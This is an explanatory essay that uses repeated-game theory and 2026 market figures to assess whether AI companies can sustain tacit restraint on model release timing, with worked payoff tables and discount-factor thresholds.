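# Tacit restraint on AI release timing: how to judge whether it will hold

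## What tacit restraint is and the game theory it needs

Suppose two AI companies compete for the same customers, and each has a finished model it could release tomorrow. Neither has promised to wait, but each holds its model back because it expects the other to do the same. If one released its model, the other would quickly follow. This is tacit restraint, in which developers delay or limit releases, without an agreement, because each expects the others to do so.

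A release here means making a model available to customers or the public. Training a model or using it only inside the company that built it does not count. A restricted release goes only to selected users, and a developer can show restraint by stopping there. A defector is a developer that releases while the others are holding back. The term implies no blame, because none of them promised to hold back.

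### Other reasons to wait

A company can hold back a model for reasons other than tacit restraint. It may have an explicit agreement with other companies, in which they have settled terms and can accuse each other of breaking them, though antitrust law may restrict such agreements. A government may have ordered the company to wait. Or the model may not be ready, which is the reason OpenAI gave for delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

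One way to separate these cases is to ask what the developer would do if a rival released tomorrow. A company under a legal order would keep waiting, as would one that believes its model is unsafe to sell. A company that waits only because its rivals are waiting would release. But outsiders seldom learn the answer, and a developer may have more than one reason to wait. For example, a developer that finds a fault in its model may take longer to repair it because no rival is pressing it to release.

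A company can hold back a release and continue development. It can use the unreleased model for its own work and train the next one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a game-theoretic study of when rival firms will slow down without government intervention, therefore distinguishes the capabilities a firm has deployed from those it has only internally. Pausing training is a separate step, and it too can be partial. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model but let smaller-scale research continue.

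### One release cycle as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Those making the choices are called players, and here they are the developers. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player. For a company, that is mostly profit, but it can also include its reputation or its fear of an accident. The stage game is a single release cycle, in which each developer chooses to wait or release and gets a payoff.

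A strategy is a player's plan for what to do in each possible situation. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Players can be stuck in an equilibrium that all of them dislike, because changing strategy helps only if the others change too. A game can also have several equilibria.

Two stage games matter most for release timing, and they differ in what a developer wants to do when it is sure its rival will wait. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does, though both prefer both waiting to both releasing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma table to describe a race, mainly between states, towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The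 same numbers can describe releases if "waits" replaces "does not race". In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by waiting and 2 by releasing. So A releases in either case. B faces the same payoffs, so both release and get 2, when each could have had 3 if both had waited. Both releasing is the only equilibrium when the developers play the game once. Learning that B means to wait gives A no reason to wait, because A earns the most by releasing while B waits.

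If the other payoffs stay the same but a developer that releases alone gets only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a company that rushed or because the early lead is worth little, the game becomes a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, waiting is best if the others wait, and releasing is best if they do not. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can catch a hare alone.

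| Stag hunt | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A releases** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game has an equilibrium in which both developers wait and another in which both release. Neither developer gains by releasing if its rival waits, so the obstacle to restraint is doubt about what the rival will do. Waiting earns 3 if the rival waits and nothing if it releases, while releasing earns 2 either way. If these payoffs are amounts of money and not just a ranking, waiting has the higher expected payoff only when A believes the chance that B will wait is above two in three. Two developers who would both prefer to wait may therefore both release because each fears the other will.

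Getting from one game to the other takes a fairly large change in payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the winner of a race may not gain lasting dominance, so they lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3. They also argue that racing makes catastrophes more likely, so they lower the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1. They correctly conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But joint restraint is also worth 3, so an actor whose rival holds back has no reason to prefer either option, and the slightest doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. Holding back becomes the better reply to restraint only when the payoff from racing alone drops below the payoff from joint restraint.

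*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) argues that which of these games AI developers play depends on how dangerous the technology is relative to the profit from developing it further. In its model, a firm prefers to keep developing regardless of what its rival does when the danger is low, but when the danger is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops. The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Somebody asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that as well.

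Fudenberg and Koh take these remarks to suggest that each firm wants to slow down if its rivals do, which is the stag hunt. But the remarks fit the prisoner's dilemma almost as well, since there too every player prefers everyone waiting to everyone releasing. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a company would still wait once it was certain that its rivals would. A public answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about that.

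### What repetition changes

Developers face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, because they keep finishing new models, and each can see what the others released last time. A developer that releases alone gains in the current cycle, but its rivals can respond by releasing in the next. If they do, the loss from a market in which everyone releases may recur in every later cycle. A developer that weighs its one-time gain against those losses may find it rational to wait, even though it would have released immediately if the game were played only once.

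For this to work, each developer must expect its rivals to respond if it releases. The simplest way to create that expectation is a trigger strategy, in which each developer waits as long as everyone waits and releases once anyone has released. In the harshest version the punishment lasts forever, while in gentler versions developers return to waiting after a few cycles. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, sets two conditions for any such response to deter. The defector must lose more from the response than it gains by defecting, and carrying out the response must be in the interest of the firms that do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat to release easily meets the second condition, because once A expects B to release in every cycle, A does best by releasing too. Whether the punishment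 is large enough depends on the payoffs.

Restraint also depends on patience, because the gain from breaking it comes now and the punishment comes later. The discount factor measures this patience as the weight, between 0 and 1, that a developer gives to the next cycle's profit relative to this one's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 in the next cycle counts as 90 today, and the same profit two cycles away counts as 81. For a firm that can borrow freely and faces no risk, Ivaldi and colleagues derive the factor from the interest rate. At 25% per cycle, it is 1 divided by 1.25, or 0.8. For an AI developer, other considerations may matter more than the interest rate. A company that is short of cash, or that expects one breakthrough to settle the contest, has good reason to care little about later cycles.

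An end that everyone can foresee is worse still, because repetition can sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma only if there is no known last cycle. If both developers know which cycle will be the last, neither can threaten to retaliate after it, so both release then. Restraint in the cycle before therefore earns no reward, so they release in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier cycle.

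Even when developers are patient and the game has no foreseeable end, repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. The repeated game has an equilibrium in which all developers wait, but it also has one in which they release in every cycle. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory identifies which equilibria firms could sustain but does little to predict which one a given industry will reach. Developers may therefore not be practising restraint even if a calculation shows that they could sustain it.

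### What the economics of prices can and cannot lend

Economists came to this problem by studying prices. Suppose two firms sell the same product well above cost. Either could take nearly all the customers by cutting its price slightly, yet neither does, and they have never discussed it. Economists call this tacit collusion. The rivals compete less hard than they could because of how they expect each other to react, not because of an agreement. The name unfortunately suggests a secret meeting. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that the firms need not communicate at all and that "tacit coordination" might be the better legal term.

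When firms tacitly hold back from cutting prices, customers pay more, just as they would under a cartel, but there may be no agreement for a prosecutor to find. Authorities that review mergers therefore want to know in advance which market conditions help such restraint last, and economists have spent decades working that out. Their work is also useful for release timing because a price cut and a release both bring a private gain now and a probable response later. The mechanism works the same way whether the restraint leaves customers better or worse off.

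In the simplest pricing example, two identical firms split the profit from a high price equally. A firm that undercuts takes the whole profit for one period, after which a price war leaves both with no profit. Half the profit in every period is worth at least as much as all of it once if the discount factor is at least one half. Below that, as Ivaldi and colleagues show, the firms cannot sustain any price above cost.

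Releases differ from prices in one large way, which is that they may not be reversible. A firm that regrets a price cut can raise the price again, and its rivals can cut and raise theirs in the meantime. The clearest case of a release that can't be reversed is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed such a model in 2025, he said he wanted to be sure it was right because the company could not take it back afterwards, as Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reported. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Copies still circulate, although the original is no longer available.

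A developer that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, but that doesn't undo all the effects of the release. Customers have moved, competitors have seen what is possible, and some may have trained their own systems on the model's answers. Switching the model off doesn't remove the technical lead behind it either. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 formal models, a firm's capability never falls.

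Among the problems economists have studied, investment in factories is closer to AI release timing than pricing is. A firm that builds a large plant while its rivals hold back presents them with what Ivaldi and colleagues call a "fait accompli", and the rivals may have no choice but to adapt. Their report cites work by the economist Kai-Uwe Kühn on a paper-industry merger, which found that restraint was impossible when demand was constant and plants never wore out. If demand grows quickly or plants wear out fast, firms have to keep building, which gives them new chances to retaliate. AI looks more like the growing market with short-lived plants, since a new model often loses its edge within months. However, the comparison fails if an early lead helps a developer build the next model sooner, because the advantage then persists.

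The same report argues that tacit collusion is harder to sustain in innovative industries. In the example of two identical firms, if there is a one-in-five chance each period that one of them makes a breakthrough that drives the other out, the discount factor needed for restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If the chance is one half or more, no amount of patience is enough. Ivaldi and colleagues also judge tacit collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because firms cannot easily watch each other's projects and the results are slow and uncertain. That judgement applies less strongly to releases, because a public release is visible on the day it happens.

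### The order of the analysis

To judge whether restraint will last, we first compare the payoffs from releasing first and from waiting, then check whether repeated competition can make waiting worthwhile. Next, we consider a danger that all developers share and the progress that rivals cannot see. We then look for a rule that developers could follow without agreeing on it, and consider how much they value their reputations and what happens when one of them releases. We turn to the releases and delays of 2026 only after these steps.

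## Setting the payoffs of releasing first and of waiting

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model ready in every release cycle. If both wait, each earns 10 in that cycle, and if both release, each earns 6. If only one releases, it earns 16 and the other earns 2. These are invented profits in arbitrary units, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Running example | B waits | B releases |
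|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 2, 16 |
| **A releases** | 16, 2 | 6, 6 |

The first-mover premium is what a developer gains in one cycle by releasing alone instead of waiting with the other developer. Here it is 16 minus 10, or 6.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer earns 6 more by releasing than by waiting if its rival waits, and 4 more if its rival releases. A lone releaser and its waiting rival earn 18 between them, so taking turns to release would bring each an average of 9, which is no more than each would earn if both waited.

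The example assumes that the two developers do better if both wait than if both release. If both wait, they keep selling their present models at present prices. If both release, neither takes many customers from the other, but each must pay to launch and run a new model and may have to cut its prices. Recent figures make this plausible. Ramp, an American payments company, tracks its business customers' AI spending. Its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill) fell 21% in a month, while AI spending in October rose only 1.65%.

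The assumption can fail, though, because new models can enlarge the whole market. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) estimates that companies' spending on language models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. In a market growing that fast, two developers might earn more by both releasing than by both waiting, and then neither would have a commercial reason to want restraint. Growth has since slowed. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian argues in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* (October 2026) that further growth will have to come from existing customers using more AI, since more than half of businesses already pay for it.

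### What the premium consists of

A developer that releases alone wins customers and revenue. It may also raise money on better terms, recruit people who want to work on the leading model, and collect user data that helps it build the next one. The spending figures below cover only customers and revenue.

Even there, the premium is smaller than the new model's sales, because some buyers would otherwise have bought an older model from the same company. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reached Vercel's AI Gateway, which gives software developers access to many companies' models. Two days later, Astra accounted for a third of the gateway's spending on OpenAI models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Without Astra, some of that money would presumably have gone to GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs half as much per token.

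How much a developer can gain by releasing alone also depends on how easily customers can switch. Many businesses can switch easily because they already buy from more than one developer. Ramp (2026) reported in May that 52% of its customers that used OpenAI or Anthropic used both. These customers can try a new model without finding a new supplier, and can go back just as easily. Long contracts could prevent switching, but from what businesses have told Kharazian, the contracts are not very restrictive.

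Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in 2025 and found that only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. Yet OpenAI's share of business usage fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. In a market that doubles in six months, a provider can keep its customers and still lose share if new spending goes to rivals. A developer that releases alone may therefore gain more from customers who are just starting to spend than from its rival's existing customers.

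Consumers seem to switch providers less than businesses do. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025), a review for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that for most of 2025 fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large provider. Only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of the four subscriptions the review compared. A company that releases early probably wins consumers more slowly than it wins businesses, but keeps them longer.

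### How long a lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026) reports that GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the top model had changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay in first place of about seven weeks.

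The seven-week figure is how long a single model leads, and a company can lead for longer by replacing its own leading model with a newer one. But rivals outside the leading group are not far behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

A short lead can remove most of the premium. Suppose a release cycle lasts 14 weeks and B responds seven weeks after A's release. A then earns at a rate of 16 for half the cycle and 6 for the other half, which averages 11, so the premium falls from 6 to 1. If B responds in less than about five and a half weeks, A earns less than the 10 it would have earned by waiting. The running example keeps the premium at 6, which assumes that B can't respond until the next cycle.

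A lead gained by breaking restraint might last less than seven weeks. In the market Epoch recorded, developers usually had to finish a better model before they could retake the lead, whereas a developer that has been holding back a finished model needs only to release it. The sales advantage could outlast first place on the index, though, because customers may take longer to leave than a rival takes to catch up.

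### What spending did after Astra and Neon

Ramp's figures show a modest gain for OpenAI in September, the month Astra launched. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points to 40.6%, while Anthropic's share rose by 0.25 points to 43.8%. Anthropic's lead narrowed from about 4.1 points to 3.2. In October OpenAI kept its gain, staying at 40.6%, but Anthropic's share rose to 44.8%, which restored its lead to 4.2 points.

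These numbers come from one payment platform with mostly American customers. They also measure how many businesses pay each developer, not how much each business pays, even though 1% of businesses account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, spending on OpenAI's tokens grew 2.1%, while spending on Anthropic's grew 0.5%.

Astra took 7.7% of all spending on Vercel's gateway in its first 12 days. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released two days earlier at the same price, took 3.7%. This too is a single platform, and Anthropic had received at least 61% of spending there in every month since December. The closeness of the two launches also limits what can be inferred about the premium, because Astra competed with another new flagship from the start, whereas the 16 in the example belongs to a developer whose rival is waiting.

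Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, appears to have drawn spending to Google without taking the lead in capability. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. On one Sunday after the launch, users of OpenRouter, a platform similar to Vercel's gateway, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. A month earlier, Google had received about a quarter of what they spent on the two companies, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026).

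That is one day on one platform, and Google had launched other Gemini 4 models in the same period. Price may explain much of the shift, since Neon costs 25% less than Claude Opus 5.5. Among large companies, Anthropic receives 55% of spending on direct access to models and Google receives 9%, according to Menlo Ventures figures cited by Zonebourse. Ramp's October figures end before Neon's launch, so they don't show whether the shift reached ordinary businesses.

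A better model does not guarantee a large premium either. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* calls Anthropic's Fable 5 the best model yet to reach the market, but a month after its release, the model accounted for only 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic models. It cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Ramp concludes that most businesses did not think the extra performance was worth the price. The sample leans towards technology companies, so Ramp suspects actual use was lower still. On Vercel's gateway, Fable 5's share of spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, as many teams moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.

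Together, the figures suggest that a release in 2026 could shift spending within days but that rivals could often win it back within weeks. They aren't enough to calculate the premium, because that would require each developer's profit with and without the release, which nobody outside the companies has.

### When an early lead might last

Some users do stay with a model after switching to it for a new capability that changes what they can do, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's traffic also published by Andreessen Horowitz. A developer that expects its next model to have such a capability should set the premium for releasing first higher than the usual turnover among top models would suggest.

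A more serious possibility is that models come to do much of the work of building their successors. A developer with the better model would then improve its models faster than its rivals, widening its lead. If releasing alone brought an extra payoff of 6 in each of five cycles, the premium would be 30 before discounting later gains.

But a developer can use a better model to speed up its research without releasing it. By holding back, it loses only what the release itself would have added to that research, such as revenue to pay for computing power or data from users. Serving customers also takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments. A developer could therefore believe that AI will soon accelerate AI research and still see little advantage in releasing first.

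Epoch's record shows no widening lead among models up to July 2026. But a lead that a company kept internal would mostly not appear there, so the record is weak evidence about this possibility.

### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a winner-take-all race to build transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends the model. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's safety is *s*, a losing team's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how bad it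 is to lose. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then almost *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it stays behind, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

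More teams increase the danger because the top two tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the model's formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. Better information can also increase the danger, because a team that learns a rival is just behind has a new reason to cut back on safety.

Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster with two teams from 67% to 42%. Bova and colleagues propose reducing enmity by having firms pledge a share of any enormous profits to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. Such a pledge is an explicit commitment, so it goes beyond tacit restraint, but it makes winning less valuable, much as a smaller premium would.

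When the race model is applied to release timing, safety corresponds to the time a developer spends testing a finished AI system. Epoch's figures suggest that the leading developers are close together, which is dangerous in the race model. But in that model the winner takes the whole prize, however narrow the win. In a market where the lead changes every few weeks, a close race also makes each win worth less. The warning therefore applies most strongly if developers expect one release to decide the race.

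### Which payoffs make cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats safety as a problem of cooperation between companies and sets out five conditions that make cooperation more likely. The first is that a company trusts the others to cooperate. The other four each correspond to a number in the running example. A company is more willing to cooperate when it gains a lot from joint cooperation (raising the 10), loses little by cooperating alone (raising the 2), gains little by exploiting others' cooperation (lowering the 16), and expects to do badly if nobody cooperates (lowering the 6).

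In a single cycle, more trust does not help while the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. If A believes that B will wait with probability *p*, A expects to gain 4 + 2*p* more by releasing than by waiting, and this advantage grows as *p* rises. But if the payoff from releasing alone falls from 16 to below 10, the game becomes a stag hunt, and trust can decide the outcome. Evidence that leads are short matters because it lowers this payoff.

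Raising the payoff of the developer left waiting is unlikely to make both developers wait. If that payoff rises from 2 to 7, A prefers to wait when B releases but still prefers to release when B waits. B has the same preferences, so the likely result is that one releases and the other waits.

### When the dilemma disappears

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, derives the point at which a race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development. The country that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates,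 both lose *c* because of the added danger.

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they face what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the structure of a stag hunt. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16.

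| One country's expected payoff | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |

If the cost is 10, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does, but if the cost is 20, it does best to keep a normal pace when its rival does too. The dilemma can also disappear even if the danger stays the same, provided that second place is worth nearly as much as first or that rushing barely improves the chance of winning. Both conditions are plausible for an ordinary model release whose lead lasts a few weeks, but less so for AGI, which Abraham and colleagues define as a sharp break from existing AI.

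Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model however great the harm, because once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm and the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if a second country accelerating added to the danger. Their model also assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, which is optimistic for rivals.

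They then let the race run over many rounds, any of which may produce AGI and end it. Until then, the countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have. If AGI is unlikely in any one round, these returns together outweigh the prize. The threat of permanent acceleration can then sustain restraint, provided that the countries earn more per round when both hold back than when both accelerate. The running example meets this condition, with payoffs of 10 when both wait and 6 when both release. But if the next round is likely to end the race, a country has little reason to fear what its rival would do afterwards.

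## Checking whether repeated competition can sustain waiting

In the running example, a developer that breaks restraint gains 6 at once and, if its rival retaliates, loses 4 in every later cycle. Whether that loss deters the developer depends on its discount factor.

### How patient developers must be

Suppose both developers follow the harshest trigger strategy, in which the punishment lasts forever. A then earns 10 in every cycle if it keeps waiting, or 16 now and 6 in every later cycle if it releases.

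Let δ be the discount factor. A profit of 1 in every cycle, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Waiting is therefore worth 10/(1 − δ), and releasing is worth 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 10 for waiting and 16 − 10δ for releasing, so A does at least as well by waiting if δ is 0.6 or more.

| Discount factor | Value of waiting | Value of releasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 22 |
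| 0.6 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 |

For other payoffs, the condition is:

δ ≥ (lone-release payoff − joint-waiting payoff) / (lone-release payoff − joint-release payoff)

The numerator is the first-mover premium, here 6. The denominator is how far the defector's payoff falls once its rival responds, here 10.

A discount factor threshold of 0.6 is easy to meet if patience depends only on interest rates, since 0.6 corresponds to a rate of 67% per cycle. With 14-week cycles and an interest rate of 30% a year, the discount factor would be about 0.93. The calculations below use 0.9.

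James Friedman proved a general version of this result in 1971. If a pattern of play gives every player more than an equilibrium of the stage game does, patient enough players can sustain it by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good. His result is one of the folk theorems, so called because many game theorists knew the original version in the 1950s before anyone published it.

The folk theorem covers many arrangements besides steady waiting. For example, A could release alone in every fifth cycle while B always waits. A would average 11.2 per cycle and B 8.4. Both exceed 6, so very patient developers could sustain even this unequal arrangement.

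### Slow responses

Suppose B needs three cycles to respond because it has no finished model to release. A then earns 16 three times before its payoff drops to 6, and the threshold rises to the cube root of 0.6, about 0.84. At a discount factor of 0.9, A still prefers to wait if B takes four cycles to respond, but not if B takes five.

Under tacit restraint, B usually has a finished model and can respond quickly. If B releases halfway through the cycle, A's payoff from releasing first falls to 11, as in the earlier calculation, and the threshold falls to 0.2.

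Long gaps between releases can also make restraint harder to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk to break up collusion. Each contract became larger and the next one further away, so suppliers had more to gain by undercutting each other and less to fear from retaliation. Restraint on AI releases could weaken itself in the same way. If developers release less often, each release is likely to be a bigger step, and rivals have to wait longer for a chance to respond in kind.

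### A race that may end

Suppose that after each cycle there is a chance *q* that the race ends for good, perhaps because somebody builds a system that makes every other model worthless. Profits in the next cycle then arrive only with probability 1 − *q*, so the effective discount factor is δ(1 − *q*). If δ is 0.9, restraint fails once *q* exceeds one third. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same adjustment whether the breakthrough comes from an existing firm or an outsider.

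The warning about innovative industries concerns breakthroughs that drive rivals out. A new model that leads for seven weeks doesn't do that, so *q* can be low even when the lead changes often.

The calculation also assumes that releasing early doesn't affect who wins. Suppose *q* is 0.2, the winner receives a large prize, and each developer normally has a 50% chance of winning it. If releasing alone raised A's chance to 60% for the next cycle only, A would break restraint for any prize worth more than about 240. That equals only 24 cycles of profit from waiting, and a developer might well expect artificial general intelligence to be worth more. So a small effect on who wins can matter more than the ordinary premium of 6.

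### New entrants

Restraint also becomes less valuable if outsiders are likely to release anyway. Suppose an outsider releases a competing model in half of all future cycles, and in those cycles A and B earn 6 whatever they did before. Waiting then protects their profits only half as often, and the threshold discount factor rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If the outsider stays in the market and never waits, its arrival ends restraint permanently. At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint can then hold only if the chance of such an entry is at most one third per cycle, the same limit as for the chance that the race ends.

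Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months, which suggests that entry by other developers is a serious problem. If the leading companies stopped releasing models and open-weight developers kept up their pace, the leaders' products would lose their advantage in about four months. Two leaders might be able to delay a release by a few weeks, but they would need other developers to join them to wait longer.

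### A lasting lead

If A keeps some of the customers it won, so that it earns 9 instead of 6 after B responds, the threshold becomes 6/7, or about 0.86. If A earns 10 or more, no amount of patience is enough, because A gains an extra 6 in the first cycle and does at least as well in every later cycle as it would have by waiting.

Ivaldi and colleagues expect this problem in markets with network effects, where customers benefit from using the same product as others. Undercutting can tip the whole market towards one firm, and its customers are then reluctant to leave. An AI model could acquire a similar advantage if software developers built their tools around it.

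A temporary lead is much less damaging. If A earned 12 in each of the three cycles after its release and 6 from then on, releasing would be worth about 85 at a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 100 for waiting.

### Growth and unusually valuable models

If profits grow by 20% per cycle, later cycles count for more, and the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5. But Ivaldi and colleagues warn that a growing market may attract entrants, whose effect can outweigh that of growth.

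Restraint is hardest to keep when the current cycle is worth much more than later ones. If A breaks restraint, it loses 4 in profit in every later cycle, which totals 36 at a discount factor of 0.9. A would accept that loss to release a model whose premium was more than 36, six times the usual premium. So developers might hold back a series of ordinary models and still rush out a breakthrough.

### Several problems at once

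In the running example with a discount factor of 0.9, restraint can survive many single changes but may fail if several occur together. Suppose the race has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each cycle, B takes two cycles to respond, and A then earns 7 per cycle instead of 6. No single one of these changes would break restraint, but together they make waiting worth 52.6 and releasing worth 53.1, so A releases.

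### Unequal developers

Each developer must pass the test separately, so restraint depends on the one with the weakest reason to wait, which may be the smaller one. In the pricing example of Ivaldi and colleagues, a firm with 30% of the market needs a discount factor of at least 0.7, because it has more customers to win by undercutting and less profit to lose in a price war than a larger rival.

The stronger firm may be the one more tempted to break tacit restraint. Suppose customers will pay up to 10 for a product that costs A 4 to make and B 5.5. If they share the market equally at that price, A earns 3 for every unit the market buys. If A undercuts B, it earns almost 6 at first. In the price war that follows, it still earns about 1.5 by selling just below B's cost. A's threshold, the minimum weight it must give next period's profit relative to this period's to keep sharing, is 0.67, compared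 with 0.5 if both had the same costs. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with a better product has the same advantage. A developer with the best model or the cheapest computing power may therefore have the least to fear from retaliation.

Developers may also differ in how patient they are. In the running example, a developer with a discount factor of 0.5 would wait only if waiting earned it at least 11. Its rival could make that possible by giving up some customers and accepting 9, but the rival would then need a discount factor of at least 0.7 to wait. Ivaldi and colleagues think firms may tacitly adjust their market shares in this way, but they consider side payments implausible without an explicit agreement.

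### More than two developers

In the simplest pricing example, two firms can sustain high prices only if their discount factor is at least one half. With *n* firms, the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*. It rises with *n* because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more to take from its rivals.

The formula assumes that the firms sell identical products at identical cost, that one firm can serve the whole market, and that a price war eliminates all profit. None of these assumptions fits AI releases well. A developer that releases alone doesn't win every customer, and developers can still make money after all of them have released.

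The running example extends to more developers if total profits stay fixed at 20 when all wait and 12 when all release. A developer that releases alone takes 80% of each rival's profit and pays a cost of 2. With two developers, this gives the original profits of 16 for the releaser and 2 for the rival.

| Number of developers | Threshold for price competition | Threshold in the extended example |
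|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, even five developers could sustain waiting, but only narrowly. A slow response to an early release, or a lasting lead from one, could make waiting fail.

Competing in several markets can make restraint easier to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that have one market to themselves and share another with a third firm. Restraint in the shared market alone would require a discount factor of at least 0.67. If the two firms give the third a larger share of that market and rely on the threat of retaliation in both markets, 0.6 is enough.

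### A known last cycle

Suppose both developers know that cycle ten will be the last, perhaps because a regulator will set release dates after that. Neither has later profits to protect in cycle ten, so both release then instead of waiting. Waiting in cycle nine can't change that, so both release in cycle nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier cycle. Game theorists call this backward induction. Each developer earns a total of 60 before discounting, instead of the 100 each would earn if both waited in every cycle.

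Restraint can still hold if developers know the race will end but don't know when. A race with a one-in-ten chance of ending after each cycle also lasts ten cycles on average, but another cycle is always possible. The chance of ending lowers a discount factor of 0.9 to an effective 0.81, still well above the 0.6 threshold.

Backward induction doesn't rule out restraint in a stag hunt. Even in the last cycle, it is an equilibrium for both developers to wait, so if they expect each other to wait, neither has a reason to release then or earlier.

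### Whether the threat is credible

If B expects A to keep releasing, its best reply is to release too. But this punishment may not last long, because after a breach both developers would prefer to return to waiting and earn 10. If A expects B to forgive it immediately, the threat of punishment does little to deter A.

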